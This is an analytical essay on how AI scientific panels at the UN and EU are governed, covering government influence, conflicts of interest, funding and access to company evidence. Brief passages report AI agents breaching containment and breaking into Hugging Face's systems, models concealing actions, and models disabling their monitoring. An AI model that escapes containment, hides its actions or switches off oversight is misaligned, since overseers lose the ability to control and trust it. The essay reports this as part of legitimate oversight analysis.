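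Governments disagreed about how much say they should have in the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts and to give the panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. But excluding governments can also skew a panel's membership, because the places will tend to go to experts who are already well known, and most of them work in rich countries.

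At the IPCC, governments and organisations nominate authors, and a Bureau of experts, whom the governments elect, selects from the nominees. Governments therefore influence who is nominated and who selects, but they do not vote on each author.

### Who employs the staff

Most panel members have other jobs, so the permanent staff who organise a panel's work, known as the secretariat, have a good deal of quiet influence. They can decide which papers members see, how long members have to read them and who writes the first draft.

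In the EU, the AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, also provides its secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The Commission's regulation makes the secretariat responsible for identifying and managing members' conflicts of interest. The panel can adopt its rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and, after consulting the chair, chooses which members carry out each task.

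The secretariat also publishes the panel's opinions, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". No government edits the opinions, but the last exception is broad enough to justify withholding an awkward one.

This arrangement makes practical sense because AI Office staff know which decisions are coming and can handle confidential company documents. The European Commission reports that at the panel's November meeting, the office set out its priorities for scientific advice and invited members to suggest topics of their own, "for discussion with the AI Office". Advice planned this way is likely to be relevant, but less likely to address questions the office would rather avoid. EFSA's staff, by contrast, do not work for the officials who decide whether to allow a pesticide. The EU could easily gain some of this independence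 by giving the Joint Research Centre sole responsibility for managing conflicts of interest and publication.

UN negotiators tried to avoid this danger. UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments wanted the UN's role confined to administration and logistics. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The resolution instead asks the Secretary-General to draw on capacities across the UN system, within existing resources.

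In practice, that office does coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates. The United Nations says the secretariat provides logistical and administrative support and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is a wider role than Oweke says governments had in mind. It also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call for a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the office has its own policy mandate. They say they have no evidence of capture. Still, a firewall would be far easier to build now than after a dispute over a report.

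The International AI Safety Report has a similar difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute helps to run the report's secretariat and also publishes results from its own tests of frontier models, which the report must then assess. Sharing that role with Mila reduces the British government's influence, although Mila is Bengio's own institute.

### Political advisers at SAGE

A government can also send its own people to a panel's meetings. In April 2020 the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings of SAGE, as had Ben Warner, a data scientist who worked with him in Downing Street. The government replied that neither was a member, and that they had occasionally asked questions or offered help. David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said that no political adviser had attended when he ran such meetings. In May King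 set up a rival group, Independent SAGE.

Some participants told the Guardian that Cummings had influenced discussions that were supposed to be impartial. Bloomberg then reported that he had pressed the scientists on why Britain should not lock down sooner. If so, he was pushing for stronger measures when many people assumed that politicians were holding the scientists back. These accounts rest largely on people's memories, often shared anonymously. The official minutes give the group's conclusions without attributing remarks to individuals, so nobody can tell from them whether he changed any advice.

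Political advisers who listen to scientists probably understand the uncertainties better than those who read a one-page summary. The risk is that advisers help to form the panel's conclusion. An AI panel could admit officials as named observers, let them ask questions, and have them leave before members settle the wording.

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

IPCC authors write chapters that run to thousands of pages, and a Summary for Policymakers of a few dozen. Governments comment on drafts of both. They accept the chapters as a whole but edit the summary sentence by sentence, at a meeting of about a week with some of the authors. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, and delegates propose changes until nobody objects. If they cannot agree, a smaller group rewrites the sentence and brings it back. The scientists can veto any change that does not reflect the scientific consensus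 (Bommasani 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

Governments can remove a true statement from a summary, but they can insert a false one only if the authors give in. In return, they are committed to the summary they approve, and are not supposed to reopen its content at the UN climate negotiations. A diplomat whose government has agreed to a sentence about sea-level rise cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists.

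The best-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. Charts in the draft grouped countries by income and showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, had produced most of the recent growth in emissions. Governments removed the charts. They were about to negotiate what became the Paris Agreement, and the existing climate treaty divided the world into developed and developing countries. Several middle-income countries feared that a new grouping would be used to argue for new obligations.

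Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates also deleted almost 75% of the section summarizing it, because they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. He complained to the IPCC's leaders that the process had sacrificed scientific integrity for political credibility, and suggested that the Summary for Policymakers was really a summary *by* policymakers.

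Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the report, saw it differently. They argued in *Science* that data on countries' emissions have political implications however one presents them. An author can group countries by income, region or treaty status, and can count this year's emissions or everything since 1850. Each choice makes different countries look responsible, and science alone cannot determine which is right. On this view, governments had noticed a value judgement in the charts and refused to endorse it.

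That is a good reason for removing one way of grouping countries, a weaker one for leaving readers with no breakdown by country group, and a weaker one still for the cuts to the text on cooperation. "Censorship" is too strong a word, since the charts stayed in the full report, where anyone could read them, but most ministers read the summary at most.

The effect of approval in Berlin may also have been unusual. In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of several IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, often by adding explanation. The dispute in Berlin concerned the responsibilities of particular countries, and delegates have less reason to fight over scientific questions such as how clouds form.

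Kari De Pryck, a political scientist, traced how another IPCC summary from the same year was written, that of the Synthesis Report, which governments approved in Copenhagen. Her research, published in 2021, describes the consensus as a compromise that authors and governments work out over a series of drafts. This summary also lost material, including a box on the climate treaty's aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Her account suggests that counting last-minute deletions will understate governments' influence, because authors who expect an objection may word the text to avoid it months earlier. Her detailed study of one case cannot show how often this happens.

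Line-by-line approval would probably work badly for AI. A report on frontier models has to discuss a few companies in two countries, so governments would be more likely to dispute it, as they did the charts, than to dispute the physics of clouds. Approval also requires consensus, so under the IPCC's rules the United States could have held up every sentence of the UN Panel's report, even though it lost the vote on the panel's members by 117 to two. Oweke notes that even in climate science, approval has become harder as the subject has become more political.

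### Leaving the text to the writers

The International AI Safety Report's writers choose its evidence and decide its final text, so no country can delete a chart. Bommasani notes that the first edition did not require sources to be peer reviewed and relied on its writers to judge each source's quality. This freedom lets the writers cover new models quickly.

The drawback is that no government has agreed to anything in the report, so a minister can praise it at a summit and later dispute its findings. This may matter little while governments use the report mainly to inform themselves, but it would matter more if they began negotiating a treaty and needed a description of the risks that none of them could reject during the talks.

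### Footnotes, votes and conferences

While governments were still negotiating the UN Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a compromise with two main committees. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report, using the work of four specialist groups. An advisory council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the experts and then the report.

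Any state on the council could add a footnote saying it disagreed, but changing the text would require the agreement of two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states. The council would aim to approve the whole report by consensus but could do so by the same majority. Morse and colleagues chose these rules because a report on AI must appear every year and covers many political subjects, so waiting for unanimity could take too long. They also expected governments to publicise and use a report they had approved. They cite as precedents the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have governing councils of 36 and 35 states.

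The footnotes are a clever idea because they let a government that dislikes a finding record its objection without depriving everyone else of the finding, and readers can see who objected. The power to amend is much harder to defend. IPCC authors can block a change that contradicts the evidence, whereas here 27 governments could overrule the experts. This could well happen, since large blocs of states often vote together at the UN. Keeping the footnotes and dropping the power to amend would be safer. The same majority rule would also let 14 states stop a report, so the experts would need a right to publish without approval.

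Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University argues that the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well but that no institution helps AI scientists reach agreement. He would give this job to researchers through NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. He suggests three pilots: a standing working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that try to settle disputed questions, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He would start with technical questions that delay policy, such as which model tests are state of the art and whether the amount of computation used in training is a good basis for regulation.

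One objection to expert panels is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. His argument is persuasive for his two examples but less so for the chance of losing control of an AI system. He acknowledges that the IPCC's focus on consensus has led it to play down extreme possibilities, which are also what AI experts disagree about most.

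The conference would be free of government editing, but it depends heavily on money from AI companies, and many attendees work for them. Bommasani thinks it could manage this much as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a conference cannot step aside from its whole industry the way a reviewer can hand a paper to a colleague. Officials would also not have helped to frame the questions. The surveys are still worth trying, because they are cheap and would show whether a panel's view is common among researchers. They would work best as a check on an official panel.

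### What the UN resolution left undecided

Resolution 79/325 sets the number of members on the UN Panel and how often it reports, but not how members should choose evidence, review drafts, settle disagreements or approve a report. It contains no rules of procedure and does not specify who should write them. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of political expediency. A plenary of all member states sets such rules at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but at the UN Panel the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to set them.

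The panel had little time, since it first met in March 2026 and had to publish a report by July. Bengio described its methods to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record of the session. Members ranked the seven working groups and picked the one that suited them best. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say in its decisions. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After meeting in Madrid in April, the panel formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

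These methods seem sensible and unusually open among the members. But the panel improvised them, and outsiders had no published rules for judging the result. At the same session, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest and how its report would reflect scientific disagreements. Tucker and colleagues raised similar questions after the report appeared, and thought it was still unclear whether governments might one day filter the panel's findings. The UN says it does not review the findings, which is welcome, but it says so on a web page and not in the resolution.

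Although governments were kept away from the text, the scientists' need to agree evidently still created pressure to soften it. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". She described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The lack of rules has some advantages. The panel can change its methods as AI changes, and it has already begun to publish thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It would be wise for the panel to write down its procedures soon, before a disputed finding gives some government a reason to write them instead. The panel must present its next annual report at a UN meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments will review the Global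 Digital Compact in September 2027, and the resolution allows them to decide then whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

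## Conflicts of interest and panel funding

A panel may favour the companies it assesses or the donors who fund it, even if no government can edit its text. A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that could sway a member's judgement or reasonably appear to. Saying that a member has a conflict does not accuse them of bias. A judge whose sister owns shares in a company might try that company's case fairly, but nobody else in court could tell whether the shares had influenced the judge, and even the judge might not know.

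### Disclosure, recusal, exclusion and cooling-off periods

Disclosure, the mildest way to handle a conflict of interest, requires members to tell the panel's managers or the public about their ties. This takes little effort and lets critics look for patterns, but members with ties keep as much influence as before. Under recusal, a member leaves the discussion, the vote or both whenever a matter involves their tie. Recusal suits a narrow tie, such as owning shares in one pesticide maker while serving on a panel that reviews hundreds of products. It suits frontier AI less well, because a few companies compete directly and a shareholder in one may gain or lose from findings about any of them.

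Exclusion keeps people with certain ties off the panel. This is certain to remove their influence, but it also removes their knowledge. A cooling-off period is exclusion with a time limit. It can make people who leave a company wait before joining a panel, or make members who leave a panel wait before working for a company.

A waiting period after service matters because members cannot declare payments they have not yet received. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had voted on drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted on or from competing firms. These payments do not show that anyone traded a vote for money, since companies and regulators both seek out leading specialists. But a member who has seen colleagues receive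 such payments after serving may reasonably expect the same.

### Ties and votes on American drug committees

The best evidence on whether financial ties affect advice comes from the FDA's advisory committees, whose outside experts vote publicly on whether drugs are safe and effective. Because the FDA also disclosed many members' ties, researchers could compare those ties with how members voted.

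In 2006, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared conflicts of interest with voting on FDA drug advisory committees, using agendas and transcripts from 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Counting each person once per meeting attended, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Some kinds of financial tie were associated with slightly more favourable votes. When the researchers recounted the votes without anyone who had a conflict, the margin usually became less favourable to the drug, but no committee's decision changed.

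Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study covered 1,379 voting members between 1997 and 2011 and separated those with ties only to the company seeking approval from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members with no ties voted for the company's position about 52% of the time. The rate was about 63% for members with ties only to that company, and about 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no bias toward the company.

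The two studies are compatible. Suppose three of a committee's 12 voters have ties only to the applicant. If each is 11 percentage points more likely to vote for it, together they add about a third of a vote on average, which would rarely change the result. If all three sat on the applicant's advisory board, each would be 32 points more likely to vote for it, and together they would add about one vote, enough to change a close result.

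Neither study can show that the ties caused the votes. A cardiologist who thinks a drug is promising may, for that reason, both advise its maker and later vote for the drug. The studies also did not test whether members with ties judged drugs less accurately than members without them.

Many outside testers of AI models work with more than one company, but Pham-Kanter's reassuring finding about people with several ties may not apply to an AI panel. The FDA's voters were judging one company's product, so ties to its rivals could offset a tie to that company. If an AI panel asked whether all frontier models need stricter safeguards, every company might prefer the same answer, and several ties could be worse than one.

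In 2020 Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled the available studies in the *BMJ* and found that advisory committee reports with conflicts of interest were 1.20 times as likely to contain favourable recommendations as those without (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.45, which narrowly includes no difference). When they added clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the ratio was 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). An effect of that size is worth guarding against, but it is far too small to suggest that experts simply vote as their funders wish.

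### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure helps only if people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest discount the advice by about the right amount. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jars closely and gave the estimators advice. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimators guessed accurately and others when the estimators guessed high.

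| What rewarded the adviser | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators who knew that their advisers gained from high guesses discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who did not know. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated more partly because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and partly because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

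The same three researchers found similar effects in 2011 with estimates of house prices. But in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, having to disclose it led many to refuse. This suggests a panel should announce its disclosure rules before anyone applies, so that candidates can sell shares or end contracts first.

Students who advise strangers about coins are a poor model of a scientific panel, whose members must defend their views to knowledgeable colleagues. But experts may not make much use of disclosures either. In a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which Leslie John and colleagues published in 2019, some peer reviewers received the authors' declarations of interest and others did not. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. Publishing members'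 ties is still worthwhile because journalists and researchers can use them, but someone also needs the authority to act on them.

### How EFSA tightened its rules

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relied heavily on disclosure in its early years, which did not satisfy its critics. In May 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to run ILSI Europe, a research organisation that food companies fund. That October the European Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four EU agencies it had examined, those for food, medicines, chemicals and aviation safety, managed conflicts of interest adequately. It found that EFSA and the medicines agency had the most developed policies. EFSA replied that it had strengthened its rules since the auditors gathered their evidence.

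In 2013, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reviewed the published declarations of 209 EFSA panel members and found that 122 (58%) had at least one tie to industry that it considered a conflict. It repeated the review in 2017 and found 46%. EFSA disputed the method. The campaigners counted ties to any company whose products EFSA might assess, while EFSA asked whether a tie was relevant to the member's own panel. By EFSA's standard, someone who advises a sweetener maker can still fairly assess a disease of olive trees. Both approaches are useful, but the campaigners' percentage measures how many members had ties to industry and doesn't show whether those ties biased their opinions.

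EFSA's current approach dates from the independence policy its board adopted in June 2017. The policy introduced a two-year cooling-off period for people who had worked for companies, consulted for them or sat on their advisory bodies in the panel's field. It also barred experts from holding financial investments in such companies. The policy is less strict about research funding, allowing private sources to provide up to 25% of the research budget an expert manages. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the cooling-off period to cover research funding too, and to apply to EFSA's whole remit.

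EFSA has long answered that stricter exclusion would shrink its pool of experts, because governments encourage universities to work with industry and many good scientists have done so. Some American evidence supports this. In 2007 Eastern Research Group, a consultancy working for the FDA, scored advisers' expertise, largely from their publications. Those who needed a waiver for a conflict of interest tended to score higher than those who did not. Congress limited such waivers that year and removed the limit in 2012, after complaints that the FDA was struggling to fill seats. Publication counts are a biased measure of expertise, though, because companies also fund research that leads to publications.

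The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, can invite specialists with conflicts of interest to share what they know, but these specialists may not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. An AI panel could consult company engineers on the same terms, and would then lose much less expertise by excluding them from membership.

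### The IPCC's confidential declarations

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review of its procedures recommended one. Authors declare relevant interests on a form before their appointment. Officials and a standing committee review the forms, which the IPCC keeps confidential. The IPCC also accepts authors from industry. A lead author of its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming worked for ExxonMobil.

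Confidentiality may encourage fuller answers, particularly about family finances, and it protects climate scientists from harassment. But outsiders must trust the committee, because they cannot study whether IPCC authors' financial interests affect their judgments, as Lurie and Pham-Kanter did for FDA advisers. This is probably less of a problem for the IPCC than for an AI panel. An oil company's scientist is one of hundreds of IPCC authors, who review published research that anyone can read. The EU's panel has 60 members, and some may see confidential company documents that no outsider can check.

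### The EU's independence rule, phrase by phrase

The EU panel's members may have to help investigate companies that their friends or former colleagues run. The European Commission reports that in the autumn panel members contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since. Any member with a stake in either company would have had a reason to make those questions easier or harder.

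Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. It defines an independent member as one who is "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the term, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Each part of this definition needs interpretation.

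Under the AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model and releases it under their own name, even free of charge. This includes OpenAI, universities that publish open models, and hospitals that build their own diagnostic tools. Many professors therefore work for a provider in the legal sense.

The term "contractual relationship" covers anyone who pays for a company's chatbot subscription and any researcher who accepts a company's terms to test a model.

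The conflict-of-interest rule applies "throughout the term of office", so it doesn't cover earlier or later jobs. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) moved the start back to the moment of application, with a deadline of 14 September 2025. Someone who left an AI company on 12 September could therefore have applied the next day. A member who leaves the panel can also join a company immediately, although EU law still forbids former members to reveal confidential information.

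The qualifier "which could affect" appears in the regulation but not in the call for applications. Without it, the rule would exclude almost everyone, including the professor and the chatbot subscriber, but applying it requires someone to judge which contracts matter. The word "could" means that a possibility of influence is enough, but the Commission's own staff make the judgement, and they have not published a list of contracts they consider harmless.

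The rule does not cover several important ties. Owning shares is neither employment nor, in the ordinary sense, a contract with the provider, so a former employee who kept valuable shares could pass. An employee of a testing organisation could also sit on the panel if they have no contract with AI companies themselves, even though their employer may charge those companies for its work and depend on good relations with them for income. The evaluator METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has received free access to models.

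The rule also doesn't cover philanthropic grants, although a small number of donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, and some of them have also financed AI companies. LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, announced in 2025 that its backers included the investor Jaan Tallinn and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, in 2017. These links are public and are not evidence about Bengio's judgement, but they show how a researcher can be independent of every AI company under Article 10 and still share a funder with one.

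### What EU members must declare

The declaration form covers many of the ties that the independence rule misses. The European Commission's template requires applicants to list jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and advisory roles from the past five years. They must also list support that they or their research institution received from any organisation with an interest in the field, including non-profits. They declare current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 per company or carrying more than 5% of its votes, relevant patents, and any interests of a spouse, registered partner, child or parent that might seem to undermine the applicant's independence. A final question covers anything else that might seem to undermine it.

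The form still has gaps. Because the threshold applies to each company separately, someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies does not have to list any of the €45,000 under investments. The form has no column for amounts, so a holding of €11,000 can look the same as one of €1 million. Applicants name the foundation that supported them but not the companies it has invested in.

Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and they also check public information such as publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or impose restrictions, such as keeping the member out of certain meetings, drafting or votes. When the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, the regulation also requires it to consider whether this would compromise the member's current work for the panel, and to reassign that work if so.

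Qualified alerts need a majority of all 60 members, so a member recused from a vote would in effect count against the alert, as an absent member does. If 12 members had to abstain because of ties to the company concerned, 31 of the remaining 48 would have to agree, or 65%. If 20 abstained, the share would rise to 78%. The panel's rules of procedure should leave recused members out of the total, if the regulation allows it.

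Members' biographies show some of the ties that expert panels on AI tend to have, such as past jobs at OpenAI or at organisations that test AI companies' models. A past job is not enough to tell whether someone favours AI companies or is critical of them. For example, Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI employees, signed a 2024 open letter calling on AI companies to let their employees warn the public about risks. Most members are academics, but universities also receive money and computing power from AI companies.

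The European Commission publishes the members' declarations in one document with their biographies. It asks search engines not to list the declarations and keeps them online only while the person is a member. Researchers who might repeat Pham-Kanter's study should save copies now. They would also need each member's votes, which the regulation does not require the panel to publish.

### Should an AI panel exclude everyone with ties?

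The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted the EU to be much stricter about conflicts of interest. In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it argued that AI companies had spent years buying influence in universities and think tanks, so the Commission could not manage conflicts and should eliminate them. The ICCL thought that enough good academics without ties to industry were available. If there were too few, those with conflicts could join the AI Act's advisory forum, where companies and campaigners give their views.

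The group also argued on legal grounds that independence protects the regulator's decisions as well as the public. The Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company could challenge a decision in court by arguing that an adviser was not impartial. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for D&A Pharma, which had challenged the refusal of its drug partly over an expert's ties to a rival product. OpenAI might likewise object to a panel member with shares in Anthropic.

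Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, wrote that the best people in AI often have research grants from industry, contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses, or policy work with companies. He thought these ties acceptable if a "decent number" of members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

The Commission had far more applicants than places, so it could probably have found 60 people without ties, but it is much less certain that they would have understood frontier models as well. A two-year wait like EFSA's would also do more harm in AI than in toxicology, where knowledge stays useful for decades. An engineer who left an AI laboratory two years ago knows how it built models that it may no longer sell. A better rule for AI would require members to sell their shares in AI companies and give up company pay, including pay that comes through an employer, but would not make former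 employees wait. Former employees could still recuse themselves from matters they had worked on. Zenner's idea of a balanced group is also sensible, but it needs a number, such as half the members having no industry ties in the past five years.

### Who pays for the UN Panel

The United Nations set up its AI panel within existing resources and has relied on donors for additional support. According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's preliminary report lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, who started eBay. The report does not disclose how much each donor gave, whether they gave money or services, or what conditions they attached. It also does not include declarations of interest for the panel's 40 members.

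Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a report warning about concentrated power in AI depended on funding from three rich countries and an Omidyar fund built on technology wealth. They proposed that the panel publish every member's interests and set up a permanent committee with rules on recusal. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money would fund a particular piece of work. Disclosure can be easy. Beneath their article, Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

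Pooling contributions would weaken the link between a donor and a finding, but it would not stop a large donor from leaving. When the United States stopped paying the IPCC in 2017, other governments had to increase their contributions. Drug regulators have more secure funding. Companies pay most of the European Medicines Agency's budget through legally required fees, which they cannot withhold if they dislike an opinion. A compulsory levy on frontier AI companies could fund a panel in the same way, although the UN has no power to impose one.

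Criticism of the panel sharpened on 25 September 2026, when an investigation in the British newspaper *Byline Times* accused it of having close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. Ahmed (2026) also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The seriousness of a conflict-of-interest charge depends on the kind of tie. Someone who owns part of Anthropic has profits to protect, unlike a donor who gave OpenAI a grant when it was a non-profit. Money paid to a panel member personally also matters more than a grant to a university where the member is one of hundreds of staff. An acknowledged conflict may even suggest that disclosure worked, provided that someone then decided what the member could do on the panel.

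The UN's answer to such concerns, which predates the article, is that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. It does not include what members disclosed, who examined the disclosures or whether anyone stepped aside. The UN also accepts members with ties that the EU forbids. Its *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among members' backgrounds, and the panel's founding resolution bars UN staff but not employees of AI companies.

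The panel's recent work gives little sign of leniency toward the companies. Four days before the article appeared, the UN Scientific Panel on AI released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the July incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. OpenAI's investors are unlikely to have wanted these findings, but a donor who worries about losing control of AI might welcome them, so critics could suspect the panel of exaggerating a risk as easily as of hiding one. Without published declarations of interest, the panel cannot easily answer either suspicion.

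The UN Panel has the weakest published rules of the four bodies compared here.

| Body | Current employees of companies it may assess | Past ties | Members' declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA panels | Excluded | Two-year wait for most company roles | Public |
| IPCC | Allowed | No fixed wait | Confidential |
| EU Scientific Panel | Excluded if the tie could affect independence | Five years declared, no fixed wait | Public during the term |
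| UN Panel | Not excluded by the resolution | No published rule | Unpublished as of July 2026 |

The UN Panel's leaders set its procedures, so they could propose rules on conflicts of interest without waiting for 193 governments to agree. They could start by asking members to let the UN publish the declarations they have already made.

### Loyalty to a research agenda

A scientist may also want a finding to be true because it would vindicate years of work. The IPCC's policy treats a strongly held view as bias, not a conflict of interest, unless the person stands to gain from it. The two are hard to separate in practice because a panel that calls a problem urgent may bring grants, students and prestige to everyone who studies it.

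There is much less evidence about non-financial ties than about financial ones. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one relevant study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2011, the IPCC announced that renewable sources could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by 2050. The figure came from the most optimistic of the scenarios it highlighted. A Greenpeace employee had helped to write that scenario, which had appeared in a scientific journal. He had hidden nothing, but the IPCC had let him serve as a lead author of the chapter that assessed the scenario.

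Members of the AI panels often share an institution or a professional network. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of its members are on the EU panel. The University of Cambridge lists five panel members who are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Membership of a large network is weak evidence of a person's opinions, but people who have worked closely together are more likely to share assumptions and may be slower to criticise each other's methods.

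Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN Panel's preliminary report gave most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risks, which some of the panel's best-known members study. They asked the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, but did not question anyone's integrity. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected instead that the report's definition of AI left out the people who design and train it, which made their responsibility harder to see. Critics can always find some slant in a report, and these critics found different ones, but a declaration of shareholdings would not have addressed either complaint.

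Excluding people for their opinions would be a mistake. Researchers tend to study the dangers they take seriously, so a panel without committed experts on loss of control would consist largely of people who never thought the subject worth studying. Researchers who have built a reputation on dismissing such dangers also have a stake. Applicants must already declare on the EU's form any roles in which they defended an opinion in the field, and the Commission can use the answers when it chooses a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. If the rapporteur on a question designed the leading test for it, at least one contributor should have criticised that test in print.

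## Getting evidence that AI companies hold

Panel members who own no AI shares and take no company money still depend on the evidence that the companies show them, and partial evidence can mislead even impartial readers. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the results that drug companies had submitted to the FDA, the American drug regulator. According to the articles, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA, which had seen all 74 trials, counted 51%. Doctors who read only the journals would therefore have overrated the drugs.

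AI panels are closer to the journal readers than to the FDA. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) observes that the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The EU has more leverage, but even there the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, according to an open letter that Uuk summarises. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on test results and the amount of computing power used.

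### How the EU panel asks for company documents

The EU panel requests company information under Article 91(3) of the AI Act, following the procedure in Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation.

1. The rapporteur for a task writes a request. It must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the material, and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
2. At least a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
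3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from the day the request is complete and, as with qualified alerts, may first ask for more information.
4. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to send the demand.
5. The company replies to the Commission, which can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
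6. The rapporteur promises to use the material only for the stated purpose and explains how it will stay confidential. The rapporteur and contributors then get secure access for a limited time, unless the AI Office foresees a security or confidentiality problem.

A request needs only 20 votes while an alert needs 31, which makes sense because members often have to see evidence before they can tell whether to worry. But the rapporteur has to describe documents that nobody on the panel has seen. A rapporteur studying loss of control might ask for every test in which a model disabled its monitoring, and never learn that the company had filed the worst case as a software fault. A broader request would catch that case, but the AI Office might reject the request as disproportionate. The panel could avoid this problem by first asking for an index of the company's tests and incidents, and then for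 particular files.

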